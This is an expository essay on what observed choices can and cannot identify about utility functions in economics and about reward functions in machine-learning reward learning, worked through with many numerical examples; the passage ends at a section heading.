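# What choices can and cannot reveal about utility: identification limits in revealed preference theory and in reward learning

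## What it means for choices to identify a utility or a reward

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what people want from what they choose. Reward learning has much the same aim in machine learning, usually in order to train a machine on the result. Economists work with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the options the chooser prefers. Machine-learning researchers work with a reward function, which gives a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of those numbers. In both fields, several functions often fit the same choices. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would single out one of them.

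Suppose a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. One utility function that fits these preferences assigns 10 to coffee, 6 to tea and 0 to water. Another assigns them 10, 2 and 0. Both functions predict the same choice from any selection of the three drinks, so we can't tell them apart from a record of such choices, however long it is.

A gamble could distinguish the two functions. We could offer the person tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water. The toss has an average utility of 5 under either function, so if people choose the option with the highest average utility, the first function predicts tea and the second predicts the toss. Doubling the first function and adding 3 gives 23 for coffee, 15 for tea and 3 for water. The toss is then worth 13, so the person still takes the tea. No gamble can distinguish this new function from the original. Asking the person how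 strongly they feel about tea might, if the answers mean anything.

The two relabellings in this example are called monotone and positive affine transformations. A monotone transformation changes the numbers in any way that keeps their order, such as from 10, 6, 0 to 10, 2, 0. A positive affine transformation multiplies every number by the same positive amount and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

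### Two fields that work backwards from behaviour

The economists who built modern demand theory in the 1870s thought of utility as an amount of felt pleasure. By the 1930s, many theorists had dropped this idea and used utility only to rank options. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) explains that demand theory did not need the amounts, because any monotone transformation of a utility function leads to the same purchases.

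Paul Samuelson argued in a 1938 *Economica* article that this retreat had not gone far enough. He wrote that even the most modern theory "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he wanted to build demand theory on observed choice. He worried that explanations based on utility were circular. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), he recalled economists who insisted that people maximise utility and, when pressed on what utility was, replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Without utility, that argument reduces to "people do what they do".

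Samuelson asked which purchases the theory forbids. Suppose a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost less, and on another day buys B when A would have cost less. No single utility function that rises with consumption can account for both purchases, so two observations are enough to refute the theory. Economists call choices rationalizable when some utility function could have produced them. Such a test can show that at least one utility function fits the choices, but not which one. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands describes the progression from felt utility to rankings to revealed preference as a series of attempts to base the theory on something more observable. He finds that its advocates never agreed on what the observable part was, and economists still dispute whether utility is anything more than a summary of choices.

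Reward learning starts from a sequential decision problem. In the version that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use, the problem has these parts:

- states, the situations an agent can be in, with a probability of starting in each;
- actions, the things it can do;
- transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
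- a reward function R, which gives a number to each step from one state, by way of an action, to the next;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A trajectory is one run through the problem, and its return is the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where R₀ is the reward at the first step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the second step adds 9 to the return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

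Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns a policy, whereas reward learning infers the reward from observed choices, mostly demonstrations or comparisons. Demonstrations record the actions an expert took in each state, and inferring a reward from them is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Comparisons record which of two trajectories or outputs a person preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, fits a reward to such comparisons and then trains the model to score highly on it.

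Estimating a reward, rather than simply copying behaviour, lets economists predict behaviour or welfare under conditions nobody has observed. Such predictions are called counterfactuals. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the Danish tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past sales offer little guidance to what Danes would do if it were much lower. Economists who estimate what car owners want can still compute a prediction. The paper's largest machine-learning example is Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Route recommendations based on it improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

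Dynamic discrete choice is the econometric study of repeated choices by people who look ahead. It arose separately from IRL, but Rawat and Rust show that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics and share the problem that many rewards can explain the same pattern of behaviour.

### Sampling error, non-identification and absence of a fact

Suppose a researcher watches one person choose between coffee and tea at breakfast on 10 mornings, and the person picks coffee on 7 of them. This is too few mornings to estimate the long-run share well. If the mornings are independent, the standard error is about 14 percentage points; after a thousand mornings with the same share, it would be about 1.4. More data of the same kind reduces this sampling error.

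Suppose the record of breakfasts were endless, so that the researcher knew the share was exactly 70 percent. Even then, the data might not determine the utilities of coffee and tea, in which case the utilities are not identified. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) defines the starting information as whatever unlimited amounts of the available type of data would reveal, and places identification logically before estimation. *A general theory of identification* (Bojinov 2020) sets out an equivalent definition that statisticians use for parametric models, in which a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always imply different distributions of the data.

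Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, give a very simple example, a normally distributed variable whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Observations of the variable reveal its variance and the difference between the two parameters, but not the parameters themselves. If the difference is 2, the values 5 and 3 fit exactly as well as 105 and 103. With outside information, a researcher could determine the values. For example, one who already knew that μ₂ = 3μ₁ could conclude that μ₁ = −1 and μ₂ = −3.

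Economists ran into the problem in practice at least as early as 1915. Lewbel recounts how Philip Wright noticed that year that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand. More years of data with the same shifts would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but would not have revealed the demand curve.

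Bayesian methods do not solve non-identification. When two utilities imply the same probability distribution over observations, Bayes' rule multiplies their prior weights by the same factor, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. Dufour and Hsiao therefore treat identification as a property of the likelihood, which the prior does not affect. They also describe weak identification, in which the data barely distinguish the candidates. In samples of realistic size, this looks much like non-identification, so the distinction between sampling error and non-identification is less sharp in practice than in theory.

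A larger sample reduces only sampling error, so the common practice of calling both of these limits "statistical" is loose. Resolving non-identification requires a different kind of data or a further assumption. Some assumptions are needed from the start. Lewbel holds that identification requires a model even in a purely experimental setting, because one must assume something about how the data were generated.

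Sometimes there is no fact to identify, so no data of any kind could settle the question. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) has an example that comes close. Between two days the temperature rises from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in Kelvin. No study could show whether the Celsius or the Fahrenheit percentage is correct, since each depends on where somebody chose to put the zero. The Kelvin figure complicates the example, because zero on that scale is a physical limit, which gives ratios of Kelvin temperatures a physical meaning. Someone who knew only the older scales might have concluded too quickly that there was no fact about temperature ratios.

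The same doubt applies to utility. If utility is an amount of feeling, there may be a fact about how much more the person gets from coffee than from tea that choices fail to reveal. If utility is shorthand for choices, there is no such fact beyond what the choices determine. The mathematics of identification is the same in both cases, so a proof that choices leave something open cannot by itself establish which case we are in. The difference still matters for what to do next, because anyone who looks for a fact that does not exist will run experiments that cannot succeed, and anyone who wrongly assumes there is no fact will settle by convention something that people care about.

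### The vocabulary at one breakfast table

To infer utilities from the 70 percent share, the researcher needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how utility produces observed choices. A common one is the logit model, called the Bradley-Terry model when the data are comparisons. It assumes that the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their utilities. The log-odds here are ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so coffee's utility is about 0.85 higher than tea's.

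Utilities of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for tea satisfy this, as do 1.85 and 1, or 10.85 and 10. All such pairs form an equivalence class, a group of utilities that we cannot distinguish with the given kind of data. Setting tea to 0 is a normalization, a convention that picks one member of the class to represent the rest. Gao insists that a proper normalization adds no information, just as writing a temperature in Celsius adds nothing to the reading.

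The class of compatible utilities depends on the behavioural model. Suppose the person always takes the better drink when paying attention, and picks at random with equal odds on inattentive mornings. The 70 percent share then implies that the person is inattentive on 60 percent of mornings, and that coffee is better than tea by some unknown amount. The class therefore contains every pair of utilities with coffee above tea, including (0.01, 0) and (1,000, 0). Both models fit the same breakfasts, so even an endless record of them could not reveal whether the logit model or the inattention model is right.

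The identified set contains all utilities that fit the data and the assumptions equally well. In the breakfast example, it is the same as the equivalence class. It can be larger when the researcher has seen only some of the choices the person might face. If the data can include choices between any two of the three drinks, but water has never been offered, the set contains one class for each possible gap between water and tea. Economists speak of partial identification when the identified set has more than one member but still rules something out. The inattention model is an example, because the data exclude every utility function that puts tea above coffee but leave the size of the gap open.

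### When the ambiguity matters

People almost always want a utility function for some further purpose, such as predicting sales, measuring the benefit of a policy or training a machine, so the practical question is whether the quantity they need takes the same value throughout the class. Under the logit model, the predicted share of coffee is 70 percent for every member, but the percentage by which coffee is worth more than tea varies. It is 85 percent if tea has utility 1 and 8.5 percent if tea has utility 10, which is the temperature problem again. Gao warns that economists do report percentage changes in welfare, and that these depend on the normalization when a model fixes utility only up to its zero point and unit. He recommends using quantities that can be written directly in terms of observables, such as choice probabilities, and otherwise checking the target quantity against the class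 before reporting it.

Skalse and colleagues put the same test in terms of reward learning. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward to the data it would generate, and an application as a function g that maps a reward to the output needed. The data suffice for the application if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Their term for the leeway an application allows is "ambiguity tolerance".

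A small example shows how much depends on g. A worker steers a cart that can go to loading dock A or B, or wait. Reaching a dock ends the run, and waiting earns 0. One candidate reward function gives 10 for reaching A and 5 for reaching B; another gives 10 for A and −5 for B. An optimal worker goes straight to A under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. Either reward function is adequate for training a robot to do the same job in the same building.

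When dock A closes, the cart goes to B under the first reward function and waits under the second. Asking a person to compare a run to B with a run spent waiting would have shown which function is wrong, but such comparisons would not determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward changes no steering decision with either dock open, but it can change the decision once an engineer subtracts an electricity cost in fixed units.

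Skalse and colleagues observe that researchers often respond to this kind of ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward is left. For the cart, a researcher might set the reward at B to zero because nobody ever went there. With the value of A fixed at 10, this gives a unique reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly. But it also implies that the worker is indifferent between going to B and waiting, which nobody observed and which is false under both candidate rewards.

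## Rankings and gambles: when only order is known, and when scale is too

Suppose a researcher knows how a person ranks every pair of options. A utility function u represents this ranking if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y. Any monotone transformation of u also represents it. Conversely, if u and v both represent the ranking, then v is a monotone transformation of u, because options with equal u have equal v, and options with higher u have higher v. The ranking therefore identifies utility only up to a monotone transformation.

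### What economists gave up and what they kept

Suppose a shopper's utility from x kilos of apples and y kilos of bread is xy. Marginal utility is the rate at which utility rises as the amount of one good increases. With 2 kilos of apples and 6 of bread, it is 6 for apples and 2 for bread. The logarithm of xy, ln x + ln y, ranks all baskets containing some of each good in the same way, but its marginal utilities at this basket are 1/2 and 1/6. Their ratio is 3 under both functions, so the shopper would give up bread at a rate of 3 kilos per kilo of apples. In general, if v = f(u), the chain rule multiplies both marginal utilities by f′(u), which cancels from the ratio.

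Demand theory needs only the ratio of marginal utilities. If apples cost 3 a kilo, bread costs 1 and the shopper has 12 to spend, the best basket under either function is 2 kilos of apples and 6 of bread, where that ratio equals the ratio of prices. The two functions also have the same indifference curves, each joining baskets that the shopper likes equally, but they attach different numbers to those curves.

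Vilfredo Pareto started from indifference curves in his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) and treated utility as an index for numbering them. John Hicks and Roy Allen went further in a 1934 article, "A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value", which rebuilt demand theory on the ratio above, called the marginal rate of substitution. They also objected that Pareto still defined two goods as complements when more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. Under xy, more bread raises the marginal utility of apples, but under ln x + ln y it has no effect, so the same shopper's goods are complements under one function but not the other.

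Economists had to give up diminishing marginal utility for the same reason. Each extra kilo of apples adds the same amount to xy but less and less to ln x + ln y. They also could no longer say that one basket was "twice as good" as another. A basket with 2 kilos of apples and 6 of bread has twice the utility of one with 1 and 6 under xy, but only about 1.4 times under ln x + ln y.

A ranking of finitely many options can always be turned into numbers, since we can give each option the number of others that it beats. For baskets that can contain any amount of each good, Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that three conditions are enough for a continuous utility function to exist. The conditions are that the person can compare any two baskets (completeness), that if they prefer basket A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity), and that small enough changes to two baskets don't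 reverse a strict preference between them (continuity).

A shopper who always takes the basket with more apples, and looks at bread only to break ties, has lexicographic preferences. These violate continuity, and no utility function represents them. For every amount of apples x, the shopper prefers x with a loaf to x without one, so there must be a gap between the utilities of these two baskets. The gaps for different x cannot overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there cannot be a separate gap for every x. Debreu's theorem guarantees that continuous preferences have at least one compatible utility function, but it does not narrow the class of compatible functions.

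### Gambles supply a scale

Suppose a person prefers C to B and B to A. The utilities u = (0, 6, 10) for A, B and C fit this ranking, and so does v = u²/10, which gives (0, 3.6, 10). A choice between B and an even gamble on A or C distinguishes the two functions. The gamble has an expected utility of 5 under both, so a person with utility u chooses B, which has a utility of 6, while a person with utility v takes the gamble, because B has a utility of only 3.6.

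Varying the odds lets us measure the utility of B. A person with utility u is indifferent between B and the gamble when the chance of C is 60 percent, and a person with utility v when it is 36 percent. Only gambles with a chance between these two values distinguish the two functions; at 70 percent, for example, both people gamble. If we fix the utility of A at 0 and that of C at 10, the utility of B is ten times the chance that makes the person indifferent. A person with utility u turns down a 50 percent chance, then accepts 75 percent and 62.5 percent, so after three questions we know that the utility of B is between 5 and 6.25. Ten questions would narrow the range to about 0.01.

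John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this method is consistent in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, whose second edition appeared in 1947. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four axioms:

- completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: a person who prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N;
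- continuity: if the person prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M;
- independence: if the person prefers L to M, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change this.

Continuity guarantees that, for some chance p, the person is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives C with chance p and A otherwise. Independence then lets us replace B with that gamble in any larger lottery. If p is 0.6, an even chance of B or A becomes a 30 percent chance of C and a 70 percent chance of A. Every lottery reduces to a gamble between C and A, and the person prefers the lottery with the higher chance of C. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1.

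By the same argument, any other function w whose expectations fit the choices must satisfy w(B) = 0.6 w(C) + 0.4 w(A). Once we choose numbers for A and C, with C higher, the number for B follows. If we choose 2 and 32, for example, B gets 20. These values are 3u + 2, and every other choice also gives a positive affine transformation of u. Squaring does not work because it does not preserve averages. The formula for v turns 5, the midpoint of 0 and 10, into 2.5, but the average of its values at 0 and 10 is 5.

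*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops a framework for agents with lexicographic preferences, uses the theorem to identify when maximising the expectation of a single number is enough. Lexicographic preferences are again excluded. Someone who always puts safety before money will refuse any chance of injury, however small, for any sum. No mixture of gaining the money and being injured leaves this person indifferent to having neither, so continuity fails.

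Choices among gambles still leave the zero and unit of utility open. They therefore cannot establish that one option is "twice as good" as another, but they do make comparisons of utility differences meaningful. The gain from A to B is 1.5 times the gain from B to C under both u (6 against 4) and 3u + 2 (18 against 12).

Choices also don't determine how one person's utility compares with another's. Suppose Ana and Ben both have utilities (0, 6, 10) for A, B and C. A planner who wants to maximize the sum of their utilities can give C to only one of them, and the other gets A. The planner is indifferent. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 5, he makes the same choices as before, but the planner now gives C to him. Setting everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 10 would restore the tie, but that scaling is only a convention.

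The scale also depends on the rule that a gamble is worth the average value of its prizes. We could use v to describe the person who keeps B if we instead valued a gamble by converting each prize's v to √(10v), averaging the results, squaring that average and dividing by 10. The even gamble is then worth 2.5, less than the 3.6 for B, so this description predicts the same choice as u, here and for every other gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result therefore singles out a scale only among functions used with plain averages, and economists dispute whether that scale measures a person's welfare.

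### Scale without risk

Choices between bundles can reveal a scale without any gambling if the values of the items add up. Suppose we offer a person one cinema voucher against two bus vouchers, then three, then four. The person takes the cinema voucher the first two times and the bus vouchers the last time. A cinema voucher is then worth between three and four bus vouchers. Offering two cinema vouchers against seven bus vouchers would show whether the ratio is above or below 3.5, and larger bundles would narrow the range further.

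A monotone transformation of the voucher values can be inconsistent with the answers to these questions. If a bus voucher is worth 1 and a cinema voucher 3.5, squaring gives 1 and 12.25. The order is the same, but the cinema voucher would now be worth more than four bus vouchers, which contradicts the last choice.

This all depends on the values adding up. A person who takes only two bus trips a month has little use for a third voucher, so their preference for the cinema over three vouchers is weak evidence of what the first is worth. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960) gives conditions under which a ranking justifies adding. A day's food, for example, has three components if we divide it into breakfast, lunch and dinner. A group of components is preferentially independent if a person's ranking of its contents does not depend on what the other components are. A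 diner who chooses red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates this condition if the wine and the main course are separate components. Debreu proved that if at least three components matter to the person, and every group of them is preferentially independent, then a complete, transitive and continuous ranking has a utility function that is a sum of one function per component. This additive function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

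The construction marks off equal steps in value. We take the improvement from toast to eggs at breakfast as one unit and look for an improvement at lunch that the person values equally. We then look for a breakfast that improves on eggs by as much as that lunch improvement is worth. This puts toast at 0, eggs at 1 and the new breakfast at 2 on the breakfast scale. Independence ensures that using dinner instead of lunch would give the same marks. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalised Debreu's theorem and argued for an algebraic approach over the more common topological one.

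Additivity restores some of what Hicks and Allen had discarded. With two goods, the theorem needs an extra condition in place of the third component, and the shopper with utility xy satisfies it. The logarithm of xy is ln x + ln y, which is the additive scale for this shopper, and on that scale marginal utility does diminish. As with gambles, the scale comes from a rule about how to combine values, and an economist who doesn't impose such a rule can go on using xy.

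The routes to a scale through gambles, independent components and random choice are similar because Debreu used the same mathematical result for all three. A more direct route is to ask people to rank differences between options. Such a ranking would distinguish u from v, because the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C under u but smaller under v (3.6 against 6.4). Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, builds on definitions by Ragnar Frisch (1926) and Lloyd Shapley (1975) to give axioms for a person who can rank both options and the differences between them. But unless we find choices that reveal these rankings, they are judgments, and a strict follower of Samuelson would not accept them as data.

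### What comparisons of behaviour reveal about rewards

In reward learning, the return of a run is by assumption a sum of rewards, so comparing stretches of behaviour is much like comparing bundles of vouchers. Suppose an agent can end its run at once with a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour, with no discounting. If each step of the detour has a reward of −4, the total is −8 and the detour is better. If each step has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the agent should leave at once. In both cases a single step of the detour is better than the exit, so comparisons of single steps cannot distinguish the two cases, but comparing the whole detour with the exit would. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show how to build tasks with this problem for stretches of any fixed length.

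Skalse and colleagues ask what a judge who makes no mistakes could reveal at best. The judge compares trajectory fragments, which are finite stretches of a run, and always prefers the one with the higher return. A fragment can be many steps long, a single step or empty. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the judge's answers, so at least this much stays open. On the other side, comparisons of single steps reveal the order of their rewards. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so comparing a step with it shows whether the step's reward is positive, negative or zero. At most, then, the data leave open the zero-preserving monotone transformations, which keep the order of the rewards and map zero to zero. (Rewards for steps that cannot occur are always free.)

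Where the class falls between these two limits depends on the environment. It is as wide as it can be in a task where the agent makes one choice, worth 6 or 10, and the run then ends. The only possible returns are 0, 6 and 10, and rewards of 3.6 and 10 would produce the same comparisons, just as u and v produced the same ranking.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the narrow end with an agent that stays in one state and can repeat either of two actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 1 + γ. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second action once. Any change to the rewards that preserves this tie must multiply both by the same number, so only their scale is undetermined. If the second action's reward were 3.5 instead, taking it once would return more than taking the first action four times (3.44)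 but less than taking it five times (4.10). These comparisons would put bounds on the ratio of the two rewards, as in the voucher example.

The remaining ambiguity matters once outcomes are uncertain. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to end in a loss of 10 or a win. If a win is worth 11, the risky action earns 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If a win is worth 9, it earns −0.5 on average and the safe action is better. In both cases, a judge who compares outcomes prefers a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss, so no number of these comparisons can reveal the best policy. Judging the actions themselves would help, because a judge can call the gamble a good decision even when it has turned out badly.

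The zero point of the reward can matter just as much. If every comparison is between fragments of the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both returns equally and doesn't affect the answers, even if the judge makes random errors. Knox and colleagues point out that this can reverse the best policy in a task where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their grid-world experiments, this kind of reward learning performed catastrophically until they added a fix. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing comparisons with the empty fragment, though few people would think to ask about it.

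### Lotteries over whole runs

Skalse and colleagues also consider a judge who compares lotteries over complete runs and prefers the one with the higher expected return. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies with the return as the utility, so these comparisons determine returns up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all returns by a number is the same as multiplying all rewards by it, but many different changes to the rewards add a constant to all returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that these changes are a restricted form of potential shaping, which moves reward earlier or later in a run.

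For example, an agent earns 2 on its first step and then chooses a last step worth 10 or 0. With γ = 0.9, the two possible returns are 11 and 2. If the first step instead earns 8 and the last step 0 or −10, the returns become 8 and −1. Both have fallen by 3, so no preference between lotteries changes, even though the better last step now earns 0 instead of 10. Returns must shift by the same amount from every possible starting state, because otherwise a lottery over starting states would reveal the change. Rewards for steps that the agent can never reach can also change without affecting preferences.

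Fragments would expose the change in this example, because the judge would no longer prefer the better last step to an empty fragment. Lotteries reveal the scale of returns but not when reward arrives, while fragments reveal the sign of each step's reward but sometimes not the scale. Skalse and colleagues show that when neither of two data sources contains all the information in the other, combining them leaves a smaller class of possible reward functions than either does alone.

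These results assume that the value of a trajectory is a sum of rewards. Debreu's theorem does not directly justify this assumption, because it requires components that combine freely, as any breakfast can go with any lunch. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that many combinations of steps in a trajectory are impossible. For example, an agent cannot leave a room it never entered. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from lotteries over histories and defines the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step is added to the history. Utility is then always a sum of rewards, but each reward may depend on everything that happened before. Making the reward depend only on the latest step requires a further axiom.

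In practice, nobody can take in a lottery over infinitely long runs, but Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that comparisons of finite stretches can be enough. They assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries, and that the person judges a stretch by imagining how the run would continue. Each stretch then stands for a lottery over its imagined continuations. If a reward function, together with an estimate of the future value of each end state, fits all the comparisons, that reward function also ranks the lotteries correctly. The person's expectations about the future can be inaccurate, but they must follow a consistent pattern that does not depend, in the long run, on where the stretch ended.

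### Trading one answer against another

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that such data cannot show which model is best. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another gives slightly better responses to two other prompts, each an improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

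Their proof uses two models, each of which is better on one of two prompts. Two people could agree on which response is better for every prompt and still disagree about which prompt matters more, and so about which model is better. The two people would give identical comparisons, so any training method that uses only these comparisons would choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them. The usual logit model is meant to solve this problem by inferring strength of preference from how often people disagree. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the logit model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

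They also show that if preferences between whole models satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, those preferences determine the reward for each response up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect how models compare, because every model has to answer every prompt. Because the multiplier is shared, a gain on one prompt can be weighed against a loss on another.

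Since comparing whole models is slow, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could say directly which model they preferred. Training on the stated payments favoured the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for a standard method that used only the comparisons. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on payments favoured the preferred model in 92 percent of those.

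This is good evidence that the payments carry information about strength of preference, but it depends on some assumptions. The payments were hypothetical, and the method treats each dollar as worth the same amount of utility. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, on the grounds that the scale of a reward can be chosen freely. That is true for one person, but when payments from five people go into one dataset, the division determines how much each person's strong preferences count, which requires the same kind of comparison as the one between Ana and Ben.

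## Shopping data: testing whether any utility fits the choices

The results on rankings and gambles assumed that a researcher knows how a person ranks every pair of options. A record of purchases contains only the prices on a few days and what the shopper bought on each. The shopper may not have a stable ranking. Economists therefore begin by asking, as Samuelson did, whether any utility function could have produced the purchases.

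### Direct and indirect revealed preference

Suppose apples and bread both cost 1 a kilo on Monday, and a shopper buys 3 kilos of each, or (3, 3) for short. On Friday apples still cost 1 but bread costs 3, and she buys (4, 1). She spent 6 on Monday, when (4, 1) would have cost only 5. Economists say (3, 3) is directly revealed preferred to (4, 1), because she bought the first basket when she could have afforded the second. The preference is strict, because (4, 1) would have left her with money for more food. On Friday she spent 7 and (3, 3) would have cost 12, so her choice does not contradict Monday's.

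A chain of purchases can reveal a preference indirectly. Suppose another shopper buys one kilo of food on each of three days:

| Day | Price of apples | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | apples |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | bread |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | cheese |

The shopper bought apples when he could have bought bread, and bread when he could have bought cheese, so he indirectly revealed a preference for apples over cheese. But on day 3 he bought cheese when apples were cheaper. The contradiction appears only when all three purchases are considered together.

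The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such loops. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, then x must not have been cheaper than y on the day the shopper bought y. GARP does permit a loop in which each basket cost exactly as much as the next would have that day, because the shopper may be indifferent among them. Samuelson's condition covered only contradictions between two purchases. Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950, and Hal Varian introduced GARP, which allows for indifference, in 1982 (Crawford and De Rock 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*). With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough, because any forbidden loop contains two purchases that contradict each other.

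### Afriat's theorem

A shopper who maximises a utility function will satisfy GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function fits all of them. Both results are restricted to utility functions for which every basket has a better one close by. Without this restriction, any purchases would fit a function that gives every basket the same utility.

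Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat’s Theorem*, reduce the problem to finding two numbers for each purchase i, a utility Uᵢ and a positive multiplier λᵢ. For every pair of purchases, these must satisfy the Afriat inequality

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) is the extra cost of basket j on the day the shopper bought basket i. We can think of λᵢ as the utility of one more unit of money that day. A basket that would have cost 2 more can then be better by at most 2λᵢ, and one that would have cost 2 less must be worse by at least 2λᵢ.

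In the two-purchase example, (4, 1) would have cost 1 less than (3, 3) on Monday, so the utility of (3, 3) must be higher by at least Monday's multiplier. On Friday (3, 3) would have cost 5 more than (4, 1), so the utility of (3, 3) can exceed that of (4, 1) by at most five times Friday's multiplier. If we set both multipliers to 1, the gap can be anything from 1 to 5. We can get any positive gap by choosing other multipliers.

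Each solution gives us a utility function for all baskets, including those she never bought. For a basket of a kilos of apples and b kilos of bread, we calculate Uᵢ + λᵢ pᵢ·(x − xᵢ) for each purchase and take the lowest result. With a gap of 1, and the utility of (4, 1) set to 0, this is

u(a, b) = min{a + b − 5, a + 3b − 7}.

The utility of (3, 3) is then 1. Every basket she could afford on Monday has a + b ≤ 6, so its utility is at most 1 and she could not have done better than (3, 3). On Friday every affordable basket has a + 3b ≤ 7, so its utility is at most 0, which is what she got from (4, 1).

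With a gap of 5, the first expression becomes a + b − 1 and the second stays the same. The new function fits both purchases just as well as the first function but ranks some other baskets differently. The first function ranks (6, 1) above (3, 3), with utilities of 2 and 1. The new one still gives (6, 1) a utility of 2 but gives (3, 3) a utility of 5. The purchases partly limit how she could rank baskets she never bought, but they don't settle this comparison. Fostel and colleagues warn against "imputing too much meaning" to the constructed function. If the shopper could not have afforded, on any shopping day, the baskets she bought on other days, the inequalities have a solution for every possible ordering of the baskets she bought.

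Their proof that GARP guarantees a solution is short when no two baskets ever tie in cost. There must be a purchase at whose prices every other basket would have cost more. Otherwise we could keep moving from each basket to one that was cheaper at the prices where it was bought, until we returned to a basket we had already visited, and GARP rules out such a loop. We set that purchase aside and solve the inequalities for the rest. Then we give its basket a utility low enough to satisfy the other purchases' inequalities and a multiplier high enough to satisfy its own. In the example, we set aside Friday's purchase, (4, 1). If (3, 3) has a utility of 5 and a multiplier of 1, (4, 1) can have any utility up to 4. If we choose 0, its multiplier can be any number that is at least 1.

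### Why purchases cannot test concavity

A utility function is concave if a mix of two baskets always has at least the average of their utilities. The functions above are concave because each is the minimum of several linear expressions, so whenever some utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. Such data therefore can't contradict or support the assumption that utility is concave.

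It may seem odd that a shopper who dislikes mixtures could never give herself away. Suppose her utility is a² + b², so that she prefers 6 kilos of either food (36) to 3 kilos of each (18). She spends her whole budget on whichever food is cheaper. So does a shopper with the concave utility a + b, who doesn't care about the mixture at all. (When the prices are equal this second shopper is indifferent among all baskets that use up the budget, so buying only one food is still compatible with a + b.)

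The two functions rank (3.1, 3.1) and (6, 0) differently, so a direct choice between these baskets would distinguish them. But a shopper facing fixed prices per kilo never has to choose between just these two. Anyone who can afford (3.1, 3.1) can also afford 6.2 kilos of the cheaper food, which the first shopper prefers to both baskets. More shopping data would not remove this limitation, because it comes from the shape of the budgets.

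Some other assumptions about the utility function are testable. Crawford and De Rock describe a test, stricter than GARP, for whether the utility function is homothetic, which would mean that a shopper whose budget doubles at unchanged prices doubles every purchase. If the data satisfy GARP but fail this test, we can reject homotheticity and keep utility maximisation.

### Measuring how far choices depart from GARP

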